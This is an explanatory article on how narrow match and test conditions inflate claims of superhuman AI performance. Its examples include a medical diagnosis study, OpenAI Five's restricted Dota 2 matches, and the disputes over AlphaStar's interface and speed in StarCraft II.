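# Restricted match conditions and inflated claims of superhuman AI performance

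## What a claim of superhuman performance asserts

Researchers and companies call an AI system superhuman when it does some task better than people do. The word became familiar through games. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and later programs overtook the best players of Go and shogi. Developers now also apply it to performance on language tests and in medicine and persuasion. Each claim rests on a match or test with its own rules, and much of the argument about superhuman AI is over whether the machine would still win under different rules.

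A study of medical diagnosis contains a true result and a much wider claim. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) gave the records of 79 emergency patients at a Boston hospital to o1, a language model OpenAI released in December 2024. At triage, when staff know least about a patient, o1 named the right diagnosis or a very close one in 65.8% of cases, compared with 54.4% and 48.1% for two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors). From this and five experiments on written cases, the team concluded that language models had reached "superhuman performance on general medical diagnostic and management reasoning".

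They also reported superhuman performance in every experiment, but their own statistics do not support this. On one set of six cases, the model's 20-point lead over doctors fell just short of significance (p = 0.055). On another set, it did not list a significantly larger share than doctors did of the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. The version published in *Science*, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), dropped "superhuman" from the title and abstract. The triage result hardly changed, at 67.1% against 55.3% and 50.0%, now on 76 cases.

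### The parts of a claim

A claim of superiority is a statement that an AI system performs a task better than a named group of humans. It has six parts, and any of them can be worded more strongly than the evidence supports.

| Part | The emergency-room experiment (2026 figures) | The 2024 wording |
|---|---|---|
| System | o1 | Language models |
| Task | Listing likely diagnoses, as a second opinion | Diagnosis and management in general |
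| Tested conditions | Text from 76 patients' records, at three set moments, in one hospital | No limits given |
| Human comparison group | Two attending physicians | Humans, no group named |
| Measure | Share of cases with the exact or a very close diagnosis, as two other doctors judged it | Quality of reasoning |
| Margin | 51 cases against 42 and 38 at triage; 62 against 60 and 53 on admission to a ward | None given |

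The margin usually gets too little attention. By the time patients reached a ward, o1's lead over the better of the two doctors was two patients out of 76, and the study found significant differences only at the two earlier moments. A model can also have the better average without being consistently better. Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, compared leading AI models with one another on ten public leaderboards. In more than half of the comparisons, the model with the better mean score failed at least one simple check: its lead was negligible compared with the variation between tasks, it did not win on a clear majority of tasks, or the ranking reversed once a few datasets were removed.

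The task is the part of a claim most easily misstated in retelling. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objected to a press release's claim that o1 beat doctors at "emergency room decisions". Both o1 and the doctors in the comparison had written lists of possible diagnoses, and neither had decided anything about a patient's care.

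### From tested to claimed conditions

The tested conditions are the rules, interface, opponents, time, tools and scoring under which somebody obtained a result. The claimed conditions are the wider range that the wording of the claim covers. An experiment estimates

P(AI wins | tested conditions),

where "wins" means beating the opponent in a match, or outscoring the human on the same item in a test. A reader of the claim takes away something else:

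P(AI wins | claimed conditions).

Inflation is the step from the first probability to the second when nothing supports it. Some arithmetic shows how much room the step leaves. Suppose the tested conditions make up a share *w* of the claimed ones. Then

P(AI wins | claimed) = *w* · P(AI wins | tested) + (1 − *w*) · P(AI wins | untested).

If a hypothetical system wins 95% of the time in tests covering 30% of the conditions in a claim, its overall win rate could be anywhere from 28.5%, if it always loses in the other conditions, to 98.5%, if it always wins in them. Repeating the same tests cannot narrow that range. That requires tests in the remaining 70% of conditions or a reason to think they resemble the tested ones.

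The further a claim goes beyond what was tested, the better that reason must be. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) considers a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Claiming that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook goes only a little beyond that result, because the techniques overlap. The same scores give much less support to the far broader claim that it has reached human-expert-level mathematical reasoning. The paper adds that a test too narrow for the broad claim may still be good evidence for a smaller one, which critics of benchmarks tend to miss. In a brief for policymakers, Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), the same group recommends checking what somebody claims, what they tested, and whether the two match.

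It is often safe to infer broader ability from a person's test score. Someone who passes the bar exam can usually do much of a lawyer's other work, because those abilities go together in humans. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) points out that exams are valid for humans only because of such correlations, so GPT-4's high bar exam score does not show that it could practise law as well as a human. Applying the same inference to AI is probably the most common mistake honest readers make with these claims.

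A study of persuasion shows unusually clearly how much one condition can matter, because the researchers varied it themselves. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with championship debaters, professional canvassers and other skilled persuaders over 18,978 conversations. The AI was more persuasive even when the experts chose their issues, researched in advance and could earn £1,000 bonuses. It kept its lead after the experts had practised against it with a coaching tool. But when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, the coached experts were as persuasive as the AI. Both results are sound. The claim that AI out-persuades experts in conversation is true of chatbots as people normally use them, with no speed limit, but the tie is evidence against the different claim that AI argues better than experts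 word for word.

Tests can also understate a system's ability. When humans set and grade a test, a system far better than the best human may score no higher than one that is only slightly better. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, imagines grandmasters grading the moves of chess programs. This method would have worked for decades, then failed once the programs began to find winning moves that the grandmasters marked as errors. Chess programs can be tested by playing each other instead, but much of medicine has no such contest, so results there may be too low.

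### Grades of "superhuman"

At its weakest, "superhuman" means better than the average person. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses it this way for language models that exceed average human accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. This is a very low bar for a skill that most people never learn, such as reading X-rays, which a first-year radiology trainee does better than the average person.

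A stronger claim is that the system beats most experts. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposed a scale based on percentiles of skilled adults: "competent" at the 50th, "expert" at the 90th and "virtuoso" at the 99th. Placing a system on such a scale requires a decent sample of experts. A system exactly as good as the median physician would beat both of two randomly chosen physicians a quarter of the time, even with no noise in the scoring. The emergency-room comparison alone is therefore weak evidence about doctors as a group, although some of the study's other experiments included far more doctors.

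Most people take "superhuman" to mean better than the best expert, and Morris and colleagues reserve the label for systems that outperform 100% of humans. Sources still disagree about whether Deep Blue qualifies. Morris and colleagues' table, as *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces it, rates Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo as virtuoso, one grade below superhuman, and the later programs AlphaZero and Stockfish as superhuman. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts Deep Blue as superhuman. The disagreement is understandable, because Deep Blue won one short match against the best player alive, and by Manheim's account chess programs took about another decade to become far better than the top grandmasters.

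The claim that no human can beat a system is stronger still, because it covers people who have studied the system and are looking for its blind spots. A program can beat the world's best player in a normal game without meeting this standard. A forum discussion, *At what point is AI judged to have "superhuman performance"*, treats being unbeatable by any human as a separate stage, which chess programs have reached.

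These grades do not measure breadth. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reserves the term "artificial superintelligence" for systems that far surpass humans across virtually all tasks, which excludes AlphaGo however well it plays Go.

### Average case, worst case and Elo ratings

The last two grades differ in whether they refer to average-case or worst-case performance. Average-case performance is how well a system does against typical opponents or on typical inputs. If opponent *o* turns up with probability *q*(*o*), average-case performance is the sum of *q*(*o*) · P(AI wins | *o*) over all opponents, so it changes when the mix of opponents changes. Worst-case performance is the smallest value of P(AI wins | *o*) for any opponent, however rarely that opponent turns up.

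Suppose an AI wins 95% of its games against ordinary players and the top human wins 90%. The AI is better on average. But if its losses come from a kind of position that an opponent can steer towards, an opponent who knows this can beat the AI in far more than one game in twenty. (Exploitability, a related measure in game theory, is how much a best-responding opponent gains against a fixed strategy, above the value of the game under optimal play.) *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes this gap between average and worst-case performance in Go, where programs far exceed humans on average but good worst-case play remains an unsolved problem.

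A medical AI has no opponent trying to exploit its weaknesses, but it can still do badly on some kinds of cases. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, another of the Science Media Centre's experts, noted that the emergency-room study does not analyze where o1 fails. If most of its errors were on elderly patients or people who do not speak English, for example, its average performance would not show this.

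Claims about games often rest on Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each player has one number. If player A's rating exceeds player B's by *d* points, A's expected score (a win counts 1, a draw ½) is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Player A's expected score against player B, E, is 0.50 when their ratings are equal, 0.76 when A leads by 200 points, and 0.91 when A leads by 400. After each game, A's rating changes by a fixed constant times (actual score − E), and B's changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, so surprising results shift the ratings most.

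The Elo formula assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. It also assumes that the odds multiply. Leaving draws aside, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, so if A is a 10-to-1 favourite over B, and B over C, then A must be a 100-to-1 favourite over C. Games may not follow this rule. Suppose that, as in rock, paper, scissors, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each at odds of 10 to 1. If all pairs meet equally often, the three ratings settle at the same value. If A and C never meet, A settles 800 points above C, and the formula gives A a 99% chance in a game that C would win ten times out of eleven. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that whenever the true odds don't multiply in this way, the final ratings depend on who plays whom.

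According to *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023), real games tend to mix transitive and cyclic patterns of wins. In Go, for example, the attacking programs in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) are part of a cycle, since they beat KataGo, a program stronger than any human professional, but lose to amateurs. A rating therefore depends on the conditions under which it was measured, including the pool of opponents.

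### Why researchers restrict conditions

A restriction is any test condition that makes the tested task narrower than the one named in the claim. The same experiment can therefore be restricted relative to one claim and complete relative to another. Every test must have some limits, and Salaudeen and colleagues call it intractable to build a tailored evaluation for every claim. Restricted tests are also practical because a fixed set of questions takes little human effort to reuse. Oh credits public benchmarks with speeding up progress by making comparisons reproducible.

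In medicine, safety is also a reason to restrict conditions. A second opinion that only graders read cannot hurt a patient, so it is sensible to try this before a trial in live care. Other restrictions isolate a skill. Giving o1 and the doctors the same text removes bedside examination from the comparison and leaves the reasoning, much as the speed limit in the persuasion study helped show where the AI's advantage came from.

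A restriction is not a sign of bad faith. Both versions of the diagnosis study describe the emergency-room task as a proof of concept and list its limits. The claim still became broader in press coverage. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) quotes Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, as saying "It works for making diagnoses in the real world", though it also reports that the model worked from text alone.

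Loose wording in a claim of superiority does the most damage when another argument relies on the claim. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. A forecast is a dated or probabilistic prediction of what AI systems will be able to do. Either may take a claim of superiority as a premise, but how broad the claim must be varies considerably. Google DeepMind's safety paper cites the victories in chess, Go and shogi to argue that human ability need not be a ceiling for AI. Average-case superiority at a few games is enough to support that argument, and the later defeats of Go programs do not undermine it. A safety case that depends on a system withstanding people who are trying to beat it would need more than average-case superiority.

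## Simplified rules: OpenAI Five and Dota 2

OpenAI Five was a program that played the team video game Dota 2. Its matches show unusually well how simplified rules affect results, because OpenAI lifted most of the restrictions in stages during 2018 and 2019 while it kept playing strong human teams. It lost to professionals in August 2018 and beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) cites the second result as proof that a system trained by playing against itself can reach "superhuman performance on a difficult task".

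### The game

Two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy's base. An evenly matched game takes about 45 minutes. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities, for the whole game. Heroes earn gold by killing enemies and weak computer-controlled soldiers, and spend it on items that heal them or make them stronger. A courier, a unit that cannot fight, carries these items from the shop to the heroes.

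Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings, so players plant wards, which work like hidden cameras. They also fight over Roshan, a powerful monster that usually takes most of a team to kill. Whoever kills it gets an item that brings one hero straight back to life.

Before the game starts, professional teams take turns choosing heroes from a pool of more than 100. This draft is a contest in its own right because some heroes work well together and some are good at beating particular others. *What to pay attention to in the OpenAI Five Benchmark* explains that replacing one hero out of five can change a team's whole strategy.

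### The restrictions of June and August 2018

When OpenAI (2018) introduced OpenAI Five in June 2018, the system had beaten several amateur teams and won two of its first three games against each of two stronger teams, one of them semi-professional. Those games used simplified rules. Both sides played the same five heroes, so there was no draft. Players could not place wards, fight Roshan, use items that grant invisibility, or control summoned creatures or illusions (copies of a hero). The rules also banned six other items. Each team had five couriers that enemies could not kill, while the standard game at the time gave each team a single courier, which could die.

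OpenAI acknowledged that wards and Roshan were central to professional play, and that the fixed heroes made the game very different from Dota at the top level, though less different from ordinary public games. Paez, in *Elon Musk's OpenAI Dota Dreamteam Sounds Pretty Weak, Actually*, complained that the system had been "training on easy mode" and would never beat good strategists until it learned the missing parts. This was a fair reply to OpenAI's plan to beat professionals that August, but in July OpenAI brought back wards and Roshan and replaced the five fixed heroes with a pool of 18, as PC Gamer's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bots remove 'significant' match restrictions* (2018) reported. Many commenters had expected these changes to take another year.

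The next test was the Benchmark, a public match on 5 August against five players from the top 0.05%, four of whom had played professionally. OpenAI kept the five invulnerable couriers and the bans on summons, illusions and a few other features. It also had to forbid players from using the couriers as scouts or shields, because a unit that cannot die is excellent in both roles.

OpenAI Five won the first two games, in 22 and 25 minutes, in large part because of its draft. With 18 heroes there are about 11 million possible match-ups between two teams, few enough that OpenAI (2018) computed the system's estimated chance of winning each one and then searched for the best pick at each turn. The estimate was 95% after the first draft, although human observers thought the teams were about even, and 76% after the second. For the third game, OpenAI let the audience choose the system's heroes, and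 the audience deliberately chose badly. The estimate fell to 2.9%, and the humans won.

These percentages came from a network trained on games between copies of the system, so they are only a rough guide to its chances against people. But the swing from 95% to 2.9%, on the same day against the same opponents, shows how much could depend on the lineups. The small pool spared the system from learning another hundred heroes, but it also made an exhaustive search of possible drafts feasible and made much of what the humans knew about other heroes useless.

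### How one rule produced a playing style

Each team had five invulnerable couriers, one per hero, and this seemingly minor convenience changed how the game was played. In a normal game, a hero who is low on health has to abandon an attack to heal. With a private courier, the hero can have healing items delivered continuously to the front line and keep advancing towards the enemy's base. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) attributed the system's "signature high-pressure playstyle", in which all five heroes attacked almost constantly, to the extra couriers. Many observers felt that they were no longer watching real Dota.

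A rule that is the same for both teams can still favour one of them. OpenAI Five had only played with five couriers, and had spent the equivalent of thousands of years learning to use them. Its opponents had learned when to attack and when to retreat in the standard game, where attackers run out of health.

The match times that Berner and colleagues list do not support the idea that the system's quick wins depended on the couriers. With one courier, later versions beat the professional team Alliance in 17 minutes and the world champions in 21. With five couriers, the system lost two games to another professional team, Team Secret, after 49 and 39 minutes. Early versions tended to win quickly if they got ahead and lose slowly if they fell behind, whatever the courier rule. The final version also attacked hard when it was ahead, but had learned to avoid fights and gather resources when it was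 behind.

The standard game has since moved towards the restriction. Engadget's *Dota 2’s massive update delivers two new heroes and more* (2019) reported that Dota's developer, Valve, gave every player their own courier in November 2019. These couriers can die, and Dota 2 Wiki's *November 26, 2019 Patch* (2019) lists their starting health as 70, so the new rule falls between the two that OpenAI used. The game changes every few weeks, so a claim about "Dota 2" needs a date as well as a list of restrictions.

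### The losses at The International

In August 2018, OpenAI Five played two exhibition games at The International, Dota's annual world championship. Each team had one courier, which could be killed, and a third party chose the lineups. OpenAI Five lost to the Brazilian team paiN Gaming after 52 minutes, and the next day to a group of Chinese stars after 46. OpenAI said the system had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games.

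OpenAI had removed the courier rule only days earlier, but said it did not believe the change had caused the losses. It blamed bugs, too little training, and the parts of the system that still ran on hand-written rules.

There is decent evidence on OpenAI's side. The opponents were much better than those at the Benchmark: paiN was among the top 18 teams in the world, and the Chinese players had won about $1 million each on average. The private games against Team Secret on 9 August are stronger evidence. They were played with five couriers and a normal draft, and Team Secret won two out of three, so a professional team could already beat the system under the courier rule that suited it. OpenAI did not expect to win at The International either, and had put its chances at 30–40% beforehand, according to an interview in The Outline.

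However, the system had very little time to adjust to the one-courier rule. OpenAI wrote on 23 August that training with one courier had begun six days earlier. Berner and colleagues' log dates the switch to 18 August, four days before the first game. At the pace recorded in that log, only about 4% of the system's training before the first game was under the new rule. A system that has learned to rely on constant healing will tend to keep attacking when it should retreat. OpenAI had expected the switch to make the system worse for a while, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it made no difference less than a week later.

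The courier rule was also one of many things that changed that week. The system moved to a new version of Dota on 17 August. The next day, the team changed the courier rule and removed some of the system's inputs, listed in the log as "cheating" observations. Engineers adjusted the learning rate by hand in the last days before the event. The Register (2018) reported that they also changed the training rewards after the first defeat. Third-party lineups replaced the exhaustive draft that had helped the system so much at the Benchmark. Two games are too few to separate these effects. Playing the same version against the same team under both courier rules might have isolated the effect of that rule, but Berner and colleagues report no such comparison.

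The likeliest reading is that the system would have struggled against these teams anyway, and that the courier change made things somewhat worse. What happened next matters more for judging the restriction:

| Date | Opponents | Couriers per team | Lineups | OpenAI Five's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2018 | OpenAI staff; audience members | Five | Same heroes on both sides | 4–0 |
| 5 August 2018 | Mostly former professionals | Five | Two drafted, one chosen by the audience | 2–1 |
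| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | Five | Drafted | 1–2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming; Chinese stars | One | Chosen by a third party | 0–2 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | One | Two preset, one drafted | 3–0 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | One | One preset, one drafted, two with the same heroes on both sides | 4–0 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | One | Two drafted, one "reverse drafted" | 3–0 |
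| 13 April 2019 | OG | One | Drafted | 2–0 |

After The International, the system won all twelve of its listed games against professional teams, all with a single courier. Five of these games used preset or identical lineups, so an exhaustive draft cannot explain those wins. The old courier rule may have helped the system in August 2018, but by October the system could win without it.

The main change was more training. OpenAI (2019) reports that the system's experience grew from about 10,000 years of play before The International to about 45,000 by April, and that the April version beat the August version in 99.9% of games. OpenAI notes that this win rate overstates the improvement, because both played on a version of Dota that only the newer one had trained on.

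### Seventeen heroes out of 117

OG, the winner of The International in 2018, was the reigning world champion when it lost to OpenAI Five in San Francisco. Berner and colleagues list two remaining differences from the regular game. Players chose from 17 heroes (OpenAI had dropped one of the 18 after an update changed his abilities) and could not use a few items that let one player control several units at once.

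The number of possible match-ups is a matter of simple counting. The first team chooses 5 heroes out of 17, and the second chooses 5 out of the remaining 12. Writing C(*n*, 5) for the number of ways to choose 5 things out of *n*,

C(17, 5) × C(12, 5) = 6,188 × 792 = 4,900,896.

The full game had 117 heroes, which gives

C(117, 5) × C(112, 5) = 167,549,733 × 134,153,712 ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁶,

or about 22 quadrillion. The 17-hero game therefore contained roughly one in 4.6 billion of the possible match-ups. Professionals had slightly less choice than this implies. According to Raghuram, in *Valve adds Aghanim’s Scepter upgrades to all 117 Heroes*, two heroes, Io and Mars, entered the professional draft format only with the 7.22 update, and the OG match used version 7.21d. Without those two, the share is about one in 3.8 billion.

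Either figure makes the tested game look vanishingly small, but the size of the gap depends heavily on what one counts:

| Unit | With 17 heroes | With 117 heroes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single heroes | 17 | 117 | 14.5% |
| Pairs of heroes | 136 | 6,786 | 2.0% |
| Teams of five | 6,188 | 167,549,733 | 1 in 27,000 |
| Match-ups of two teams | 4,900,896 | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 4.6 billion |

Most Dota skills carry over from one match-up to another. If players had to learn each match-up from nothing, the last row would be the right one, but no human could play Dota either. Whichever heroes are on the map, a player has to collect gold, judge when a fight is worth the risk, defend buildings and keep track of enemies out of sight. A team that does these things better than the world champions with 17 heroes has shown a good part of what it would need with 117.

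The small hero pool did make the task easier, because each added hero increases the number of possible match-ups between two five-hero teams. At 45 minutes a game, 45,000 years of play is about 500 million games, or roughly 100 for every match-up in the 17-hero pool. In the full game, almost every match-up would have been new to the system. The system would also have needed another way to draft heroes, since a table of estimates that took one second to fill for 17 heroes would take about 145 years for 117.

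Even within the pool, the system did not master every hero. It had trouble with the geometry of Fissure, an ability of the hero Earthshaker, and so rated Earthshaker lower than human players do. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), a review of fairness in matches between AI systems and humans, relays a critic's broader warning that strength in a few parts of the game, such as team fights, could be mistaken for all-round competence. The twelve wins over four professional teams make this less of a concern for the 17-hero game, but they provide little evidence of how the system would handle heroes it never encountered.

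### The attempt at 25 heroes

OpenAI tried to enlarge the hero pool. Training had slowed very little when the pool grew from 5 heroes to 18, and OpenAI expected the same for larger pools. After The International, it spent several weeks training agents with up to 25 heroes. These agents reached about the 95th percentile of Dota players and were still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the OG match. The 95th percentile is far below professional level in a game with at least half a million people online at a time.

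OpenAI had not had time to investigate the cause, but it offered three possible explanations: the network might have been too small, the larger pool might have needed a better way of matching opponents in training, or the new heroes might have needed longer to catch up with the old ones. In the third case, a newly added hero would face opponents who were already experts with theirs, and would lose too much to learn quickly. OpenAI thought all of these problems could be solved.

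An experiment in the technical paper seems to support this optimism, though less than it first appears to. Berner and colleagues trained systems on pools of different sizes and compared their early progress. Training with 80 heroes ran at about 0.8 times the speed of training with 17, so they guessed that a full-length run would need around 20% more time to reach a similar level, although a speed of 0.8 actually means 25% more. But to keep the comparison fair, they tested every system on the smallest pool, which had only five heroes. The experiment therefore measured how much practice with 75 other heroes slowed a system's progress with those five, not how well it played the other 75. The 25-hero attempt is more direct evidence, and it went worse.

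A better reason for optimism is Rerun, a second system that OpenAI trained from scratch after the OG match. It trained with the final rules and all 17 heroes from the start, used about a fifth of the computing power, and won over 98% of its games against the version of OpenAI Five that had defeated OG. Adding parts of the game to a half-trained system was evidently a poor way to train, even if the team could not have known the final rules in advance. A system that started with a larger pool of heroes might avoid the problem of later additions having to catch up.

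### The hand-written parts

In the match against OG, hand-written rules still decided the order in which OpenAI Five's heroes improved their abilities, which items they bought, which of those items they kept ready for use, and where the courier went. OG's players could make all these decisions themselves, so the rules did not make the game easier for the machine in the way that the smaller hero pool did.

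The scripts qualify the claim that self-play produced the result, because the system relied on the judgement of people who knew the game about what each hero should buy. OpenAI varied the purchases during training, using statistics from human games, so that the system would not depend on its opponents buying the same items. But the match probably understates how strong a program could be, since a fixed list of purchases cannot be adapted to what the opponent is doing. Berner and colleagues believed that the system would eventually play better without the scripts, but they kept them because it was already winning.

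Removing a script also caused problems. When the team first let the network decide when to pay gold to revive a dead hero immediately, it made worse choices than the script had, and the rest of its strategy began to adapt to these bad decisions. The team had to introduce the change gradually, in a growing share of training games.

### The system and the method

The OG result supports the strong claim that in April 2019 the system could beat the world champions at a version of Dota 2 limited to 17 heroes and missing a few items. It does not extend to the full game, in which OG's players could have chosen from a hundred more heroes that the system had never trained with. The system would probably have lost under those conditions.

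The record is more favourable to claims about OpenAI's method. In June 2018, wards, Roshan, a real draft and the single courier all looked like serious obstacles, but ten months later the system was beating professionals with all of them in place. The same approach could probably have handled the remaining heroes with a fresh start and a larger budget. But the one attempt to add more heroes had fallen short, and the match with all 117 never took place. Two days after the OG match, OpenAI announced that it was retiring the system from competition, with only four days of games against the public still to come.

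## Interface advantages: AlphaStar and StarCraft II

DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professional StarCraft II players in December 2018. Most of the argument about OpenAI Five concerned the rules of the game, but AlphaStar's critics objected to how it saw the game and gave orders. A better interface can give one side a large advantage even when both play by the same rules.

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the blog post that announced the wins, described matches played "under professional match conditions" and "without any game restrictions". This was untrue of the interface but roughly true of the rules, although every game used the same map and both sides always played the same one of the game's three races.

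### How people and AlphaStar played

StarCraft II is a real-time war game, usually with two players. Each picks a race (Terran, Zerg or Protoss) with its own units and strategies. Players start with a few workers, gather resources, and build a base and an army while trying to destroy the opponent's buildings. A typical game lasts about ten minutes. As in Dota 2, players see only what is near their own units, and a "fog of war" hides the rest.

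A human player sees even less at any one moment, because the screen shows only part of the map and a small overview of the whole. To follow a battle elsewhere, the player has to move the game's camera and lose sight of the current area. To give an order, the player selects units with the mouse, or with a key assigned to a group of them, and then chooses a target, and each step takes time and can go wrong.

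AlphaStar received a list of units and buildings with their attributes, such as location, damage and available actions. It gave commands as unit identifiers and coordinates, so it could not misclick or press the wrong key. In the December matches, the list covered the whole map except areas under the fog of war. Korzekwa (2019) points out in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* that AlphaStar therefore spent no actions on looking around. It could also control units in several places at once more easily.

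DeepMind argued that AlphaStar had an implicit focus of attention because it switched between contexts about 30 times a minute, much like professional players. But that rate only reflects where AlphaStar acted, and a player who acts in one place at a time still benefits from knowing what is happening everywhere else.

### Ten wins and a loss

AlphaStar played its first professional opponent, Dario Wünsch (TLO), on 12 December. He normally played Zerg, but had to play Protoss, the only race AlphaStar had learned. AlphaStar won 5–0. A week later it beat Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa) by the same score. MaNa was a much harder test, since he specialized in Protoss and was among the ten strongest Protoss players in the world.

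DeepMind kept the results secret until a live broadcast on 24 January 2019, when MaNa played one more game. He faced a new version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera around the map and could see only about a screenful at a time. MaNa won with harassment tactics that the program handled badly.

DeepMind attributed AlphaStar's ten wins, a small sample, to better decisions "rather than superior click-rate, faster reaction times, or the raw interface". This claim goes well beyond what can be inferred from the score, and the evidence for it was weak.

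### Why average speed misleads

Players measure speed in actions per minute (APM). DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 APM over the matches, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and reacted after 350 milliseconds on average. These figures seem to show that AlphaStar was slower than both men.

Korzekwa, who worked for the research group AI Impacts, checked what the actions were. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 APM and MaNa 270. MaNa also had the higher five-second peak, at 615 APM to AlphaStar's 495. But he reached it early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either any new orders. AlphaStar reached its peak in a battle that probably decided the game, while moving units into position, picking off the weakest enemies and using special abilities to disable others.

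To find out how fast people are in combat, Korzekwa reviewed 15 recordings of professional tournament games. The players often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat, where holding down one key can order a whole batch of new units. In combat, their peaks were mostly between 200 and 350. A few were higher, but he found no clear case above about 450 after discounting commands unrelated to the fighting. One professional won a game with a combat peak of only 215.

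AlphaStar's actions per minute (APM) peaked close to 500 or higher during combat in every game it won against MaNa. It had 14 five-second stretches of combat in which it averaged more than 400 APM, without wasted clicks.

Korzekwa judged by eye which moments counted as combat, and he is not an expert player. However, he looked for recordings of exceptionally fast players, which should have made the humans look faster, so the gap is probably real.

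A cap on average speed does not prevent this. If a player spends a share *f* of the game in combat, at *c* actions per minute, and the rest at *r*, then

average APM = *f* · *c* + (1 − *f*) · *r*.

Suppose that combat takes up a tenth of the game. A program that makes 500 APM in combat and 144 otherwise averages 180. A human who makes 300 in combat and 267 otherwise averages 270. The program has two-thirds of the human's average speed, but is 1.7 times as fast in combat, when speed matters most. If a rule limited the program's average to the human's 270, it could keep its pace outside combat and make 1,400 APM in combat.

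A cap on peak APM would not have worked either, since MaNa's highest peak was above AlphaStar's. A fair comparison also requires both sides' actions to be of the same kind. In two games against StarCraft's built-in opponent, Korzekwa raised his average from 50 to 130 APM by adding pointless key presses, and played about as well as before.

Five days after announcing AlphaStar, DeepMind added a clarification that rapid-fire keys had inflated TLO's actions-per-minute figure, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. It did not change its conclusion that AlphaStar won because it made better decisions.

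Korzekwa thinks AlphaStar probably won through speed, though he is less sure of this than many of DeepMind's critics. Speed can't be the whole explanation. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that earlier programs could make tens of thousands of actions per minute and see the whole map at once, yet none had beaten even a strong amateur. AlphaStar must have been much better than these programs at building an economy and an army. But against a professional who could also do those things well, it may have won because of its control in battle.

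### Three explanations of the January loss

The version of AlphaStar that lost to MaNa used a camera instead of the whole-map view, but it had also trained for only seven days, half as long as the versions that beat him in December. The loss therefore doesn't show how much the whole-map view was worth. Korzekwa considers three explanations: AlphaStar could not cope with the camera, it had trained too little, or it had always had flaws that a good player could exploit and MaNa had now found one.

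He thinks the camera and the short training are the more likely explanations. The January version seemed worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map and less willing to split its army, which would be expected of a program that had to remember what it could no longer see. The versions that played TLO had trained for about as long as the January version, and they lost 94% of their games against the versions that later beat MaNa.

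DeepMind's ratings fit poorly with both of these explanations. It had trained two new versions for seven days, one with the camera and one with the whole-map view. Both exceeded 7,000 points on its internal leaderboard, above its estimates for TLO and MaNa, and the camera version was almost as strong as the other. If those ratings were right, neither the camera nor a week of training should have seriously handicapped AlphaStar against MaNa. But the ratings came from games between programs, which may never have used his tactics. This makes a long-standing flaw more plausible, although a strong player could also lose a single game by playing badly.

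More games against MaNa could have separated the explanations, if he had used his January tactics in all of them:

| Version of AlphaStar | If the camera was to blame | If short training was to blame | If the flaw was there all along |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, 14 days of training | Loses | Wins | Loses |
| Whole map, 7 days of training | Wins | Loses | Loses |
| Whole map, 14 days of training | Wins | Wins | Loses |

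Each row would need a fair number of games. The causes could also combine, since a program might need longer training because the camera makes the game harder. DeepMind already had whole-map versions with both amounts of training, but has not reported any such games.

Later evidence gives some support to the idea of lasting flaws. From July 2019, newer versions played anonymously on the public European ladder, an online ranking that matches players of similar skill. Korzekwa looked at recordings players had posted of games they suspected were against AlphaStar. The suspected AlphaStar sometimes trapped its own units behind its buildings, crowded its army into a dangerous bottleneck, or stuck with a failing plan. Some of the suspected accounts had reached Grandmaster, the rank of the top 200 players in a region. Of the versions DeepMind later described, only those with at least 27 days of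 training were that good, so longer training had evidently not removed such mistakes. But these versions also used a camera, so the ladder games cannot rule out the camera as a cause.

### The ladder test

The version that Vinyals and colleagues described in *Nature* in October 2019 met several of the objections. It played all three races on four of the seven maps then in use, the minimum that human players had to accept. It saw the map through a camera and could make at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. It reacted about 110 milliseconds after an observation and had to set the time of its next observation in advance, on average 370 milliseconds ahead.

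The five-second window was the important change because it stopped the program from saving up its actions for a battle. The program now averaged slightly more effective actions per minute than its human opponents, but its peaks were much lower than theirs. This reversed the December pattern and was much fairer.

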